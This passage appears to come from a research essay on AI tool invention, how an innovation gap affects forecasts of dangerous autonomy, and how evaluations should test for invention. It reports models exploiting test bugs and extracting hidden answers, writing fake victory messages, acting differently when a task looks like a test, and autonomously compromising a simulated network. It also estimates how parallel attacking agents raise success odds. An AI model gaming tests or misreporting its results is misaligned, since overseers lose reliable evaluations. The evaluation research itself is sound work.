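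The copies also wrote hundreds of computer programs and ran thousands of numerical checks. Apparently nobody specified these tools. However, the model was working in Claude Code, a system built for programming, where writing a program to test an idea is routine. The programs may be closer to a wild crow's stick tools than to a new invention, and the mathematical result is better evidence of innovation.

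These cases show that some AI systems can produce something new, but not how often they do. OpenAI started work on every open Millennium Prize problem and a few others, then moved agents to the most promising one.

### What defenders can reply

People posed these problems and a computer could check the answers, but that doesn't rule out innovation. In the hook task, too, an experimenter sets the problem by putting the bucket in the tube, and the child can easily tell whether the sticker has come out. If those conditions ruled out innovation, none of the children or birds in these experiments would count as having innovated.

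The same facts are a better argument against expecting equal success elsewhere. When a system can check its answers, it can try hundreds of bad ideas and keep only the good one. It cannot select ideas this way for work such as Fable 5.2's poetry website, where success is a matter of taste.

Defenders can also point to AI's reliance on earlier mathematicians. Guillen (2026), in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, applies the cultural-technology view to mathematics and argues that mathematicians should take pride when a model produces a new idea, because the idea draws on what their community has built. He wrote most of the essay before the Navier–Stokes announcement, and he thinks the importance of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's ideas supports his view.

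This debt to earlier work supports the claim that models depend on human knowledge, but it doesn't show that they only pass it on. Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta Magazine that it would have been nice to finish the problem himself. If he had, nobody would have called the last step mere transmission. People depend on earlier work too. Neldner and colleagues point out that individual invention alone cannot account for the complex tools of human societies, which also require people to learn from one another and improve on what they learn. The debt is still relevant to how much the model invented, since Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were the ones who broke with the usual methods.

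Another mathematician, Collas (2026), argues in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that the real product of mathematical work is human understanding, and that theorems and proofs are a residue. Guillen makes a similar point. They may be right about what mathematics is for, but an animal's hook counts as an invention even if the animal doesn't understand it, and the same standard should apply to a proof.

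The best remaining reply is that mathematics does not require a system to investigate the physical world. Gopnik said after her Los Angeles talk that she would revise her view if a system could explore the external world by itself and change what it thought as a result. She did not mean checking numbers on a computer, though that is also a kind of exploration. She was still defending her position in July, in *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (Gopnik, 2026), before the Navier–Stokes proof.

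This reply keeps the theory testable, because a particular kind of success would count against it. But it also narrows the claim considerably, from "models cannot innovate" to "models have not yet shown the kind of innovation that comes from exploring the world independently." If defenders instead treat every new result as a recombination of old patterns, no result could prove them wrong.

### Explanation, description or method?

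The distinction between using and inventing tools does not explain uneven AI capabilities in general, because many known failures occur on tasks that require no invention. For example, a model may be misled by the irrelevant detail that five kiwis are small, or remember its moves worse from images than from text.

Performance is also uneven within invention. AI agents have finished a proof that experts could not, while other models did not try combining two shards. The distinction would explain uneven performance only if most of a model's strengths were in using tools and most of its weaknesses were in inventing them. The evidence doesn't show this for any single model. The mathematical results came from unreleased systems that are much stronger than the models in the Lomekwi experiments, and nobody has published results for one of those systems on both kinds of task.

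The gap between using and inventing tools describes one part of AI's unevenness, though the gap in models seems to differ from the gap in children. Children seem to have trouble with inventing itself, whereas the models in the long-division test mostly needed a reason to search, and Claude made progress on its problem after someone told it to try again. For models, the important difference may be between inventing a solution when asked and looking for a better method without being asked. An open mathematical problem can't reveal a weakness of the second kind, because there is no known method and the model has to find a new one. The weakness is more likely to appear when the model already has a method that works well enough.

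The animal and child studies are most useful for their methods. Researchers can score each step separately, change how much a hint reveals, and add a control task in which the new tool would not help. These methods can show where a failure occurs, even if its cause differs between a child and a model. Finding the cause requires other experiments, such as Tsiokos's, which change how a network learns and then measure what it gets wrong.

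## What would an innovation gap mean for forecasts of dangerous autonomy?

An AI system might be able to carry out every step of a harmful plan except one that needs a new idea. Its scores on the other steps would then make it look more dangerous than it is. Because of this innovation gap, forecasts based on general capability scores could predict dangerous systems too early. But the gap protects people only until someone supplies the missing idea or a model produces it.

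### What counts as dangerous autonomy

Dangerous autonomy is an AI system's ability to pursue harmful or uncontrolled ends over many steps without human help. Some AI companies publish safety frameworks with thresholds for parts of this ability. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can, without human intervention, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and write working attacks on them. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out novel attack strategies against well-defended targets when given only a high-level goal.

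Both criteria in OpenAI's definition require innovation, so a model that could only run published attack software would not qualify, however skilled it was.

The threshold describes what a model can do. A model with no inclination to attack anything can still reach it, because a criminal could supply the goal.

Many forecasters are more concerned with AI research. If AI could do its developers' jobs, it could build better successors with little human involvement, a process called recursive self-improvement. That might leave people little time to find and fix problems. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the claim that AI will soon fully automate AI research from the claim that progress will then keep accelerating until AI is superintelligent. Someone could accept the first claim and doubt the second.

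### The bottleneck argument

If a harmful task requires an invention and the agent cannot succeed by grinding, G is zero in the formula S = CRE + G, so success is the product of curiosity, recognition and efficiency. With hypothetical values of 0.9 for both curiosity and efficiency, and 0.02 for recognition, which is Qwen3.5 27B's score in the long-division test, the agent would succeed in about 1.6% of its attempts (0.9 × 0.02 × 0.9).

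The three scores average 0.61, so a forecaster who used the average would greatly overestimate the risk. Even perfect curiosity and efficiency would leave success at 2%. But if recognition were 0.60, as it was when Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues told the model that one of the tools worked, success would rise to 49%.

The bottleneck matters much less if grinding works. If grinding worked in 30% of the attempts in which the agent did not build the tool, the overall success rate would be about 31%, even with a recognition probability of 0.02. Grinding may work for some hacking, because an agent can try known techniques one after another or search large amounts of code for mistakes.

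The cause of low recognition also matters. If a model can search but has no reason to, as in the long-division test, someone who wants to misuse it can give it one. This kind of low recognition therefore protects better against a model that starts doing harm unprompted than against one that follows a criminal's instructions.

### Repeated attempts and shared discoveries

An attacker needs only one attempt to work. If 100 independent agents each have the parts and a 2% chance of recognizing the tool, the chance that they all miss it is 0.98^100, or 13%, so the chance that at least one finds it is 87%. Allowing for failures at the other two steps, the chance that at least one completes the whole task is 80%.

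An agent that finds the solution can pass it on to other agents, which are then in the same position as a child who has just watched an adult bend a hook. In this example, agents that already know the solution succeed 81% of the time, 50 times the original rate.

Sharing helps even more when a task needs several inventions. Suppose it needs two, each with a 2% chance, and ignore the other steps. A lone agent makes both inventions in one attempt out of 2,500. If 200 agents work separately, the chance that at least one makes both is 8%. If 100 agents look for the first invention and pass it to another 100, who look for the second, the chance rises to 75%. OpenAI's staff did something similar when they passed insights between groups of agents working on the Navier–Stokes problem.

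All of this assumes that an agent can tell when it has succeeded and that its failures have few consequences. An agent can usually tell whether it has broken into a network. But a failed attack may alert the defenders, who could fix the flaw or lock the attacker out long before the hundredth attempt.

### When copies fail together

Copies of one model have the same training, so they may all miss the same idea. If a model always finds the necessary invention on 2% of problems and never finds it on the rest, its average recognition rate is 2%, but 100 copies do no better than one. If it has a 4% chance on half of the problems and none on the other half, the average is the same, but 100 copies succeed 49% of the time. A 2% average can therefore mean anything from a 2% to an 87% chance that at least one of 100 copies finds the invention, depending on how correlated their failures are.

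Data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, suggest that failures are strongly correlated across runs of the same task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take human experts between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR usually runs each task six times. If each run had independently had a 50% chance of success, GPT-5 would have failed all six on fewer than 2% of the tasks.

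A model that fails a task six times may still be able to do it, though. A model with a 2% chance of success on each attempt would fail six times in a row 89% of the time, but might still succeed within a hundred attempts.

An attacker could try to make the attempts less alike by varying the instructions or using several models. Using several models may help less than hoped, since *IDEAFix* found that different models' ideas were very similar.

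### A hardened network with no planted way in

The strongest evidence against a lasting bottleneck comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two OpenAI models had compromised Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range (a simulated company network for testing attacks). AISI gave Zero Energy stronger security controls than earlier ranges and, unlike in those, did not include a weakness for models to find.

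*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building the range with the security firm SpecterOps. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168 per run, so a hundred attempts would cost an attacker less than $20,000.

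The models did original security research without human help, forming hypotheses, running experiments, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its ranges before. Building a tool that nobody has demonstrated is innovation, though repairing one may not be. If the task required an invention, the models produced it reliably. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times in a row, which would happen only about 3% of the time if its true success rate were 75%.

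However, the conditions favored the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. All the runs used the same network, and copies of a model can succeed together as well as fail together, so the 12 successes do not show how the model would do on other networks.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* points to evasion as another possible bottleneck. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on challenges in network attack and in finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52% in evasion, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Nobody was defending Zero Energy in AISI's test, so it could not show how much weak evasion would matter in a real attack. Irregular also found that the model's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. AISI, by contrast, said its results supported OpenAI's view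 that both Astra models meet the Critical threshold. The two groups may disagree because they define "hardened" differently.

The change from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra was abrupt. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer." A single missing ability holding the older model back would explain the jump, but a task with many steps can also produce one without any such gap. A model that gets each of 30 necessary steps right 85% of the time completes the task less than 1% of the time, while one that gets each right 99% of the time completes it 74% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol already scored 94% and 85% on the two skills that GPT-6 Astra mastered, so small improvements throughout the attack could explain the result.

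### How long a task can AI finish?

Forecasts of autonomy often rely on METR's time horizon, which measures how hard a task an AI agent can complete, not how long it can work alone. METR times skilled people on many tasks, then fits a curve to the agent's results on those tasks. In simple form, the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.

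Time horizons have grown faster than close observers expected. In January 2026, when the longest was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, she considered this much too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours (Cotra, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). METR published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. If that continued, they would grow tenfold in a year.

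The precise figures are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) calculated that other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

Increasing task length by the same factor can also add different amounts of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for the systems hardly changed between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily. It therefore increased much less from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases in length.

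The main problem for the bottleneck argument is that a task's length doesn't show how much invention it requires. A task might take a person a week because it has hundreds of routine steps, or because the person has to think of something new. A model could have a long horizon on average and still fail nearly every task of the second kind.

Horizons also vary widely by type of work. METR's suite consists mostly of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks with answers a computer can check. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. The November update added tasks that require judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue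 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing an evaluation is closer to invention than most coding is, so the result gives some support for an innovation gap. But the models may have had plenty of ideas and been unable to tell which were good.

### Benchmarks and real work

Evidence from inside AI companies also suggests that models are less autonomous than their benchmark scores imply. In October 2026, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

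Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared companies' data on their own use of AI with time horizons extrapolated from METR's results. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this difference may arise because METR's tasks are self-contained, while a company's own work depends on a lot of background knowledge. Even so, the extrapolations are poor forecasts of how AI performs on real work.

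Even the strongest public models have this problem. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organization's standard for its employees. The two models named in the title had the highest scores on Epoch AI's general capability index.

These findings are good evidence that models lack something, but not that they lack the ability to invent. A model may fail at office work because it lacks context, makes careless mistakes or misjudges what its manager wants. People may also steer AI-written code because company policy requires it, even when the model could have finished alone.

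### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

If invention were a severe bottleneck in AI research, faster coding would do little to speed up progress. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which drew on extensive access to the company, estimates that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that AI's own research work probably caused most of the acceleration, and it observed no bottlenecks that would prevent more.

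A doubling of research speed limits how large a bottleneck invention could have been. Suppose research steps happen in sequence and AI cannot speed up invention at all. Then invention could have taken at most half of the total time before the speed-up, since research could not otherwise have doubled in speed even if every other step had become instantaneous. At the low end of METR's range, though, invention could have taken up to 77% of the time. The limit is also weaker if causes other than AI's research work contributed to the speed-up.

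A smaller bottleneck could still matter later. If invention originally took 10% of research time, research could become at most ten times as fast until AI learned to invent. Similarly, Davidson thinks the doubling rules out the strongest bottleneck views, but not the possibility that a shortage of computing power for experiments slows progress later.

The evidence behind the estimate is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's experience may not be typical, since Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress in October, according to Decrypt.

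The most prominent recent forecast nevertheless expects full automation soon. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. All its authors think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately and substantially slow development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, so the forecast is less reliable if such an estimate doesn't generalize far.

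### Delay followed by a jump

An innovation gap could delay dangerous autonomy and make its arrival more sudden. Success rose so steeply in the earlier example because curiosity and efficiency were already high. If both had been 0.3, the same change in recognition would have raised success only from 0.2% to 5%. The longer the other abilities improve while the gap persists, the larger the jump when it closes. Someone tracking only overall success would see years of near-zero scores and could easily mistake them for evidence of safety.

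The case for delay is strongest if each new problem needs its own invention. Children who had learned to make a hook from a pipe cleaner did not transfer the lesson to wooden dowels. If models are similar, a hint that gets an agent past one obstacle may not help with the next, and an attacker would have to keep supplying ideas. Even with recognition at 0.60, a plan that needed five separate inventions would succeed only 8% of the time, assuming each invention had the same independent chance and everything else went perfectly.

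The case for a jump is strongest if a general change closes the gap, such as training that makes models investigate unfamiliar objects. Every copy of the model would gain that tendency at once, and it would help with many problems. The largest Qwen models changed their behavior after a one-sentence hint, so such an obstacle might not be hard to remove.

Forecasters cannot yet estimate how much either effect matters, because no published study appears to measure tool innovation and dangerous autonomy in the same models. Nobody knows whether GPT-6.2 Astra would combine two unexplained shards, or whether a model that ignores them would also fail to break into Zero Energy.

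## How should capability evaluations test for invention?

A test of invention must give the agent the option of not inventing. Researchers who study animals and children have found ways to do this and to avoid subtler mistakes, and most of their methods also work for AI agents.

### Leave the choice to the agent

The instructions should state the goal without mentioning tools, and a slower route to the goal should stay open. Without that route, the agent soon gets stuck, which is a strong clue that it should try something else. The test then can't show whether the agent would look for a better method while an adequate one was working.

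The slower route also needs the right difficulty. If it nearly always works, ignoring the tool is sensible, as it often was for Qwen3.5 27B in long division. Evaluators could vary the budget so that the slower route succeeds in 95%, 80%, 50% or 20% of runs. If an agent builds the tool more often as the slower route fails more often, it is responding to the tool's value. The instructions should not ask for brief thinking or few actions, because such requests discourage experiments.

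Evaluators should record when the agent first holds the parts, each attempt to combine them, whether it builds the tool and whether it then finishes the task. Otherwise, strength at one step can hide a failure at another. They should also record failed attempts, like the children's hooks that were too wide for the tube.

Some agents will solve a task in a way that nobody intended. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model sometimes exploited bugs in the test or broke the rules, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its 50% time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted these runs as failures and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Scoring such runs is even harder in a test of invention, because finding an exploit can itself be inventive. Evaluators should decide in advance which methods they allow, tell the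 agent, and report successes by other methods separately.

### Add a version in which the tool is useless

An agent may make tools out of habit. In *CUAWright* (2026), an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol saved at least one program or similar file in 85% of a set of realistic computer tasks. It made 776 such files and ran only a quarter of them more than once. But a program can be worth writing for a single use. In one task, the agent combined all the images in a folder into one picture so it could look for medical records in a single step.

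To tell whether an agent builds a tool for a purpose or out of habit, evaluators can add a control that Betty the crow never had, a task in which the tool would not help. If the folder held only one image and the agent still wrote a program to combine images, it would be following a routine. In the locked-door game, evaluators could give the agent every key at the start and leave the shards in place. An agent that built the machine in 60% of ordinary games and 5% of these would be building for a purpose, while rates of 60% and 55% would suggest a habit. The agent must be able to see that the tool is useless, because otherwise building it is a reasonable experiment.

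In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, published in *AI Magazine* in 2026, Mitchell gives six principles for evaluating AI models and describes control experiments as perhaps the most important. In one of her examples, a 2007 study, infants watched one puppet push a climber up a hill and another push it down, then usually reached for the helper. Another group later noticed that the climber bounced at the top only when it had help. When it bounced in both scenes, infants showed no preference. The original researchers disputed this, but a 2024 replication across 37 laboratories also found no significant preference.

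Careful researchers can still miss an important control, as happened in the 2007 study, which had several others. It therefore helps if other groups can add their own controls. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues have published their code and game logs, so anyone could add a useless-machine version of Lomekwi.

### One task at five levels of help

Evaluators can use a single task to find where an agent fails by varying how much help it gets. The following design is a proposal, and its figures are invented.

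A folder contains 200 messages in an unfamiliar format, and the agent has to find the ones that mention a late delivery. One command translates a single message but sometimes fails, so an agent that translates the messages one at a time succeeds within the budget about 80% of the time. The folder also contains two unexplained programs that, when joined, translate every message at once. The agent can run and join programs but isn't allowed to write its own, because a coding agent would probably write a loop out of habit.

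The agent gets one of five levels of help:

1. **Task alone.** The instructions give the goal, the budget and the commands.
2. **Hint.** They add that something in the folder can solve the task much faster.
3. **Finished tool on view.** The agent also sees a finished converter translate another folder, but can't open, copy or run it.
4. **Demonstration.** The agent also sees a record of someone joining the two programs.
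5. **Tool supplied.** The agent gets a working converter and instructions for using it.

The table shows how often three imaginary models would finish the task with the converter.

| Help | Cannot use the tool | Does not look for it | Lacks the idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task alone | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Hint | 5% | 78% | 9% |
| Finished tool on view | 6% | 83% | 72% |
| Demonstration | 8% | 90% | 88% |
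| Tool supplied | 12% | 96% | 95% |

The three models look the same when given only the task. Supplying the tool identifies only the model that can't use it. The hint separates the other two because it leads the second to search, while the third still can't identify what to look for. A fourth kind of model might improve only after the demonstration, which would suggest that it could come up with the idea of a converter but not a way to make one.

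These differences matter for forecasts because the model that doesn't look would succeed with a one-sentence hint, while the model that can't use the tool would need much more help. Evaluators should also report how often each model finishes by translating messages one at a time. If the model that doesn't look finishes this way in 80% of runs, its failure to look does little harm to its performance on this task.

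*Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) divides a tutor's help into eight steps, from encouragement to the full solution. If a model's score jumped between two levels of help in the proposed design, evaluators could add steps such as a leading question or a worked example of a different problem between them.

Each level should add only one thing. *FLUID* (2026) tests AI systems that guide people through tasks, using four levels of information that never include the reference answer. But its first level gives the system the times to speak, forces it to speak then and silences it otherwise, so an improvement at that level could have several causes. The proposed hint has a similar weakness, because it also implies permission to use the programs. An extra version could contain only the sentence "You may use anything in this folder."

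Every run should start with no memory of earlier runs. In Colbourne and colleagues' plastic box task, experience with the easier version helped children with the harder one, and a child can't forget a demonstration. Evaluators can test a new copy of a model at every level, as long as the agent keeps no notes between runs. This lets them measure how well a model copies even when it can also invent, which the standard hook task can't do for a child.

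### Limit what the model already knows

Renaming objects stops a model from recalling a recipe, but the choice of names can affect the result. In tests by Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues, Claude Opus won 26 of 40 locked-door games when objects had single-letter names, 24 with invented words and none with random strings.

Opus seems to have associated the invented words with fantasy games. In one game, it made up a hint about fusing three objects into a "masterglyph", then a sphere that could reset the vault. It also wrote fake victory messages. The random strings did not prompt such stories, but Opus still tried to use objects that did not exist.

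The difference between 26 and 24 wins could easily be due to chance, so the transcripts are the better reason to prefer letters. Without the other two versions, the zero would have looked like a complete inability to solve the puzzle, when the real obstacle was keeping track of long strings. Other tests could mislead in the same way. The researchers tried these versions only with Opus, and other models may have trouble with different names.

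Evaluators could also run a version of the test in which the two programs in the folder have meaningful names, such as "splitter" and "translator". If a model did much better with those names, it would be struggling to investigate unexplained objects, not to combine programs.

Renaming does not help if the model has seen the whole task before. METR (2024), in guidelines for testing autonomous AI, recommends using tasks with no published solution and excluding documents that contain solutions from the training data. Only a developer can exclude those documents. METR also lists signs of memorization, such as long word-for-word quotations from existing solutions, or a program that works immediately when the task normally requires debugging.

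### Separate what a model can do from what it tends to do

A test of maximum capability should give the model every reasonable advantage through elicitation, which means prompting, training or equipping it to show the most it can do. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* mentions research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. AISI also advises running a pilot study and fixing egregious failures, which would catch a problem like the random strings.

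METR's guidelines distinguish "spurious" failures, which are easy to fix and don't reflect the model's underlying capability, from "real" ones, which have no obvious fix. Evaluators correct spurious failures even in the final test. They also try to fix real failures on practice tasks, but any that recur in the final test count against the model. METR calls these recommendations informed guesses and had not tried the full method when it wrote them.

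Under these guidelines, a model fails spuriously if it uses only a few of the available tools and those tools suit the task badly. An evaluator measuring maximum capability would therefore correct a model that ignored unexplained tools. The same correction would ruin a test of unprompted behavior because it would change the behavior being measured. An evaluation needs to test both maximum capability and unprompted behavior, and score them separately.

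The guidelines also help evaluators decide which hints are fair. METR allows advice that applies to all tasks, but if a model fails because it lacked a hint about one particular task, METR counts that as a real failure. Evaluators could therefore tell a model in every prompt that unfamiliar tools are often worth trying, but telling it that something in a particular folder works would give away part of the answer. Scores obtained with task-specific hints are still relevant to misuse, because a criminal who knows the answer can give it to the model.

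The two tests should also have different limits on how many tokens (small pieces of text) a model can use. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that fixed limits can make models look much less capable than they are. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's 80% time horizon on cyber tasks from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. In a capability test, evaluators should therefore raise the limit until performance stops improving. In a test of unprompted behavior, they should compare several fixed limits, because a very high limit would let the model work slowly without running out of tokens, leaving it no reason to build a tool.

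Models may behave differently when a task looks like a test, a limitation OpenAI acknowledges in its alignment evaluations of GPT-6 Astra. Tests of unprompted behavior should therefore resemble ordinary work as closely as possible.

### Check whether the agent understood its tool

Psychologists distinguish performance, which is how a subject does on a test, from competence, which is the underlying ability. Performance can overstate or understate competence. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's beliefs because she misunderstands the wording of the question.

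*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy on a set of puzzles could both overstate and understate how often OpenAI's o3 found the intended rule. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few colored grids before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. When o3 received the grids as numbers and could run code, it solved 76% of the puzzles, compared with 73% for people, who saw pictures. But about 27% of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or not the intended one, compared with about 7% for people. When o3 received pictures, it stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but solved only 29%.

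So o3's score overstated its grasp of the rules in one format and understated it in the other. The comparison with people is less certain, because the researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules people gave alongside correct answers.

An agent can also build a tool without understanding it. An agent that combines every pair of objects will eventually build the machine in Lomekwi, but the same method is unlikely to work where there are thousands of possible combinations.

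Follow-up questions can help. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested whether five models could use the rule behind each of a set of similar puzzles in five ways: write it as a program, recognize correct examples, create a new example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a result. The models solved 63–89% of the original puzzles but passed all five tests on only 21–58%. Some of this drop comes from requiring five passes, since a model that passed each test 90% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 59% of the time. On 50 new puzzles, the models passed all five tests on 1–8%, though the researchers judged these puzzles somewhat harder than the original set.

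After an agent makes the converter, evaluators could similarly ask it to choose a working converter from several candidates or repair a broken one. They should also test whether it can apply what it learned to new materials, since children who had learned to make a hook from a pipe cleaner did not apply the lesson to wooden dowels. A second folder might use another message format and need different programs. A third might contain a ready-made converter that the agent has to take apart, like the bent wire that must be straightened. Agents that have never seen the first folder should attempt these tasks too, so evaluators can tell whether the earlier experience helped.

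### How many runs are enough?

Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues ran 20 games for each combination of model, doors and shard types. If an agent builds the tool in 10 of 20 games, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 30% to 70%. The sample for recognition may be even smaller, because it includes only games in which the agent held the parts.

Detecting rare inventions takes many more runs. To rule out an invention rate of 2% or more with 95% confidence, evaluators would need 149 runs without a success.

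Evaluations also need many different tasks, since 149 runs of one task show only how the model does on that task. Repeating each task still matters, because a model's results on individual tasks can change even when its total score barely does. In a study by Beger, Yi and Mitchell, GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 of 400 puzzles in one round and 188 in the next, but only 146 puzzles were passed both times.

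The full five-level design, with 20 tasks, a useless-tool control and 10 runs of each version, would take 1,200 runs per model. For comparison, AISI reports that Irregular's cyber challenges cost under $1 per run for easy ones, up to $20 for most hard ones and nearly $100 for a few. At $1 to $20 a run, the design would cost $1,200 to $24,000 per model, and at $100 it would cost $120,000. Evaluators could halve the number of runs by starting with just the task alone, the supplied tool and the control. If a model can't use the supplied tool, they would learn little from testing the levels in between.

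### Compare models with people under the same conditions

A low score may mean only that the tool is hard to discover. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a framework that relates AI capabilities to human cognitive abilities. To compare invention in this way, evaluators need to give people the same test. If few people thought of joining the two programs, a model's failure to do so would not be a weakness peculiar to AI.

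For a fair comparison, people and models should have the same information and the same practice with the commands, but the practice must not include joining programs. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that people sometimes get instructions and practice that models do not. But people who have to track 200 messages and a list of unfamiliar commands may fail for reasons unrelated to invention, as probably happened in CreativityBench.

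The people also need to be new to the task. Beger, Yi and Mitchell kept a new puzzle if at least one of two or three team members other than its author could solve it. This check shows that a puzzle is solvable, but not how often ordinary people would solve it.

### Do artificial games predict real work?

The main objection to such tests is that an agent that ignores a shard named "k" may still write useful programs at work, where tools have names, documentation and an obvious purpose. Mitchell says benchmark performance rarely predicts what models can do in the real world. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues also accept that their results may not apply in settings where prior knowledge is widely available.

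Games are better than real work for finding the cause of a failure. When an agent writes a program at work, it is hard to tell whether the agent worked out the idea, recalled it or followed a habit. The objection to games is still reasonable, because real work is better for finding out how often a failure matters.

Evaluators can test for invention by placing opportunities for it in realistic tasks. They might ask an agent to correct the same kind of error in 5, 50 or 500 documents and record when it stops editing by hand and makes a tool. The five-document task would serve as a rough control, since a tool would save little work there.

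They could then check whether models that do well in the games also make useful tools at work. This would take many models, because with only ten, a correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.9, which is too wide to be much use. They would also need to account for general capability, since stronger models tend to do better on most tests.

An experiment on a single model could be more informative. If advice to investigate unfamiliar objects makes the model build more tools in a game, evaluators can give it the same advice in realistic tasks. If it then builds more useful tools in those tasks, but not in the control tasks, that would be good evidence that the game measures a tendency that matters in realistic work.
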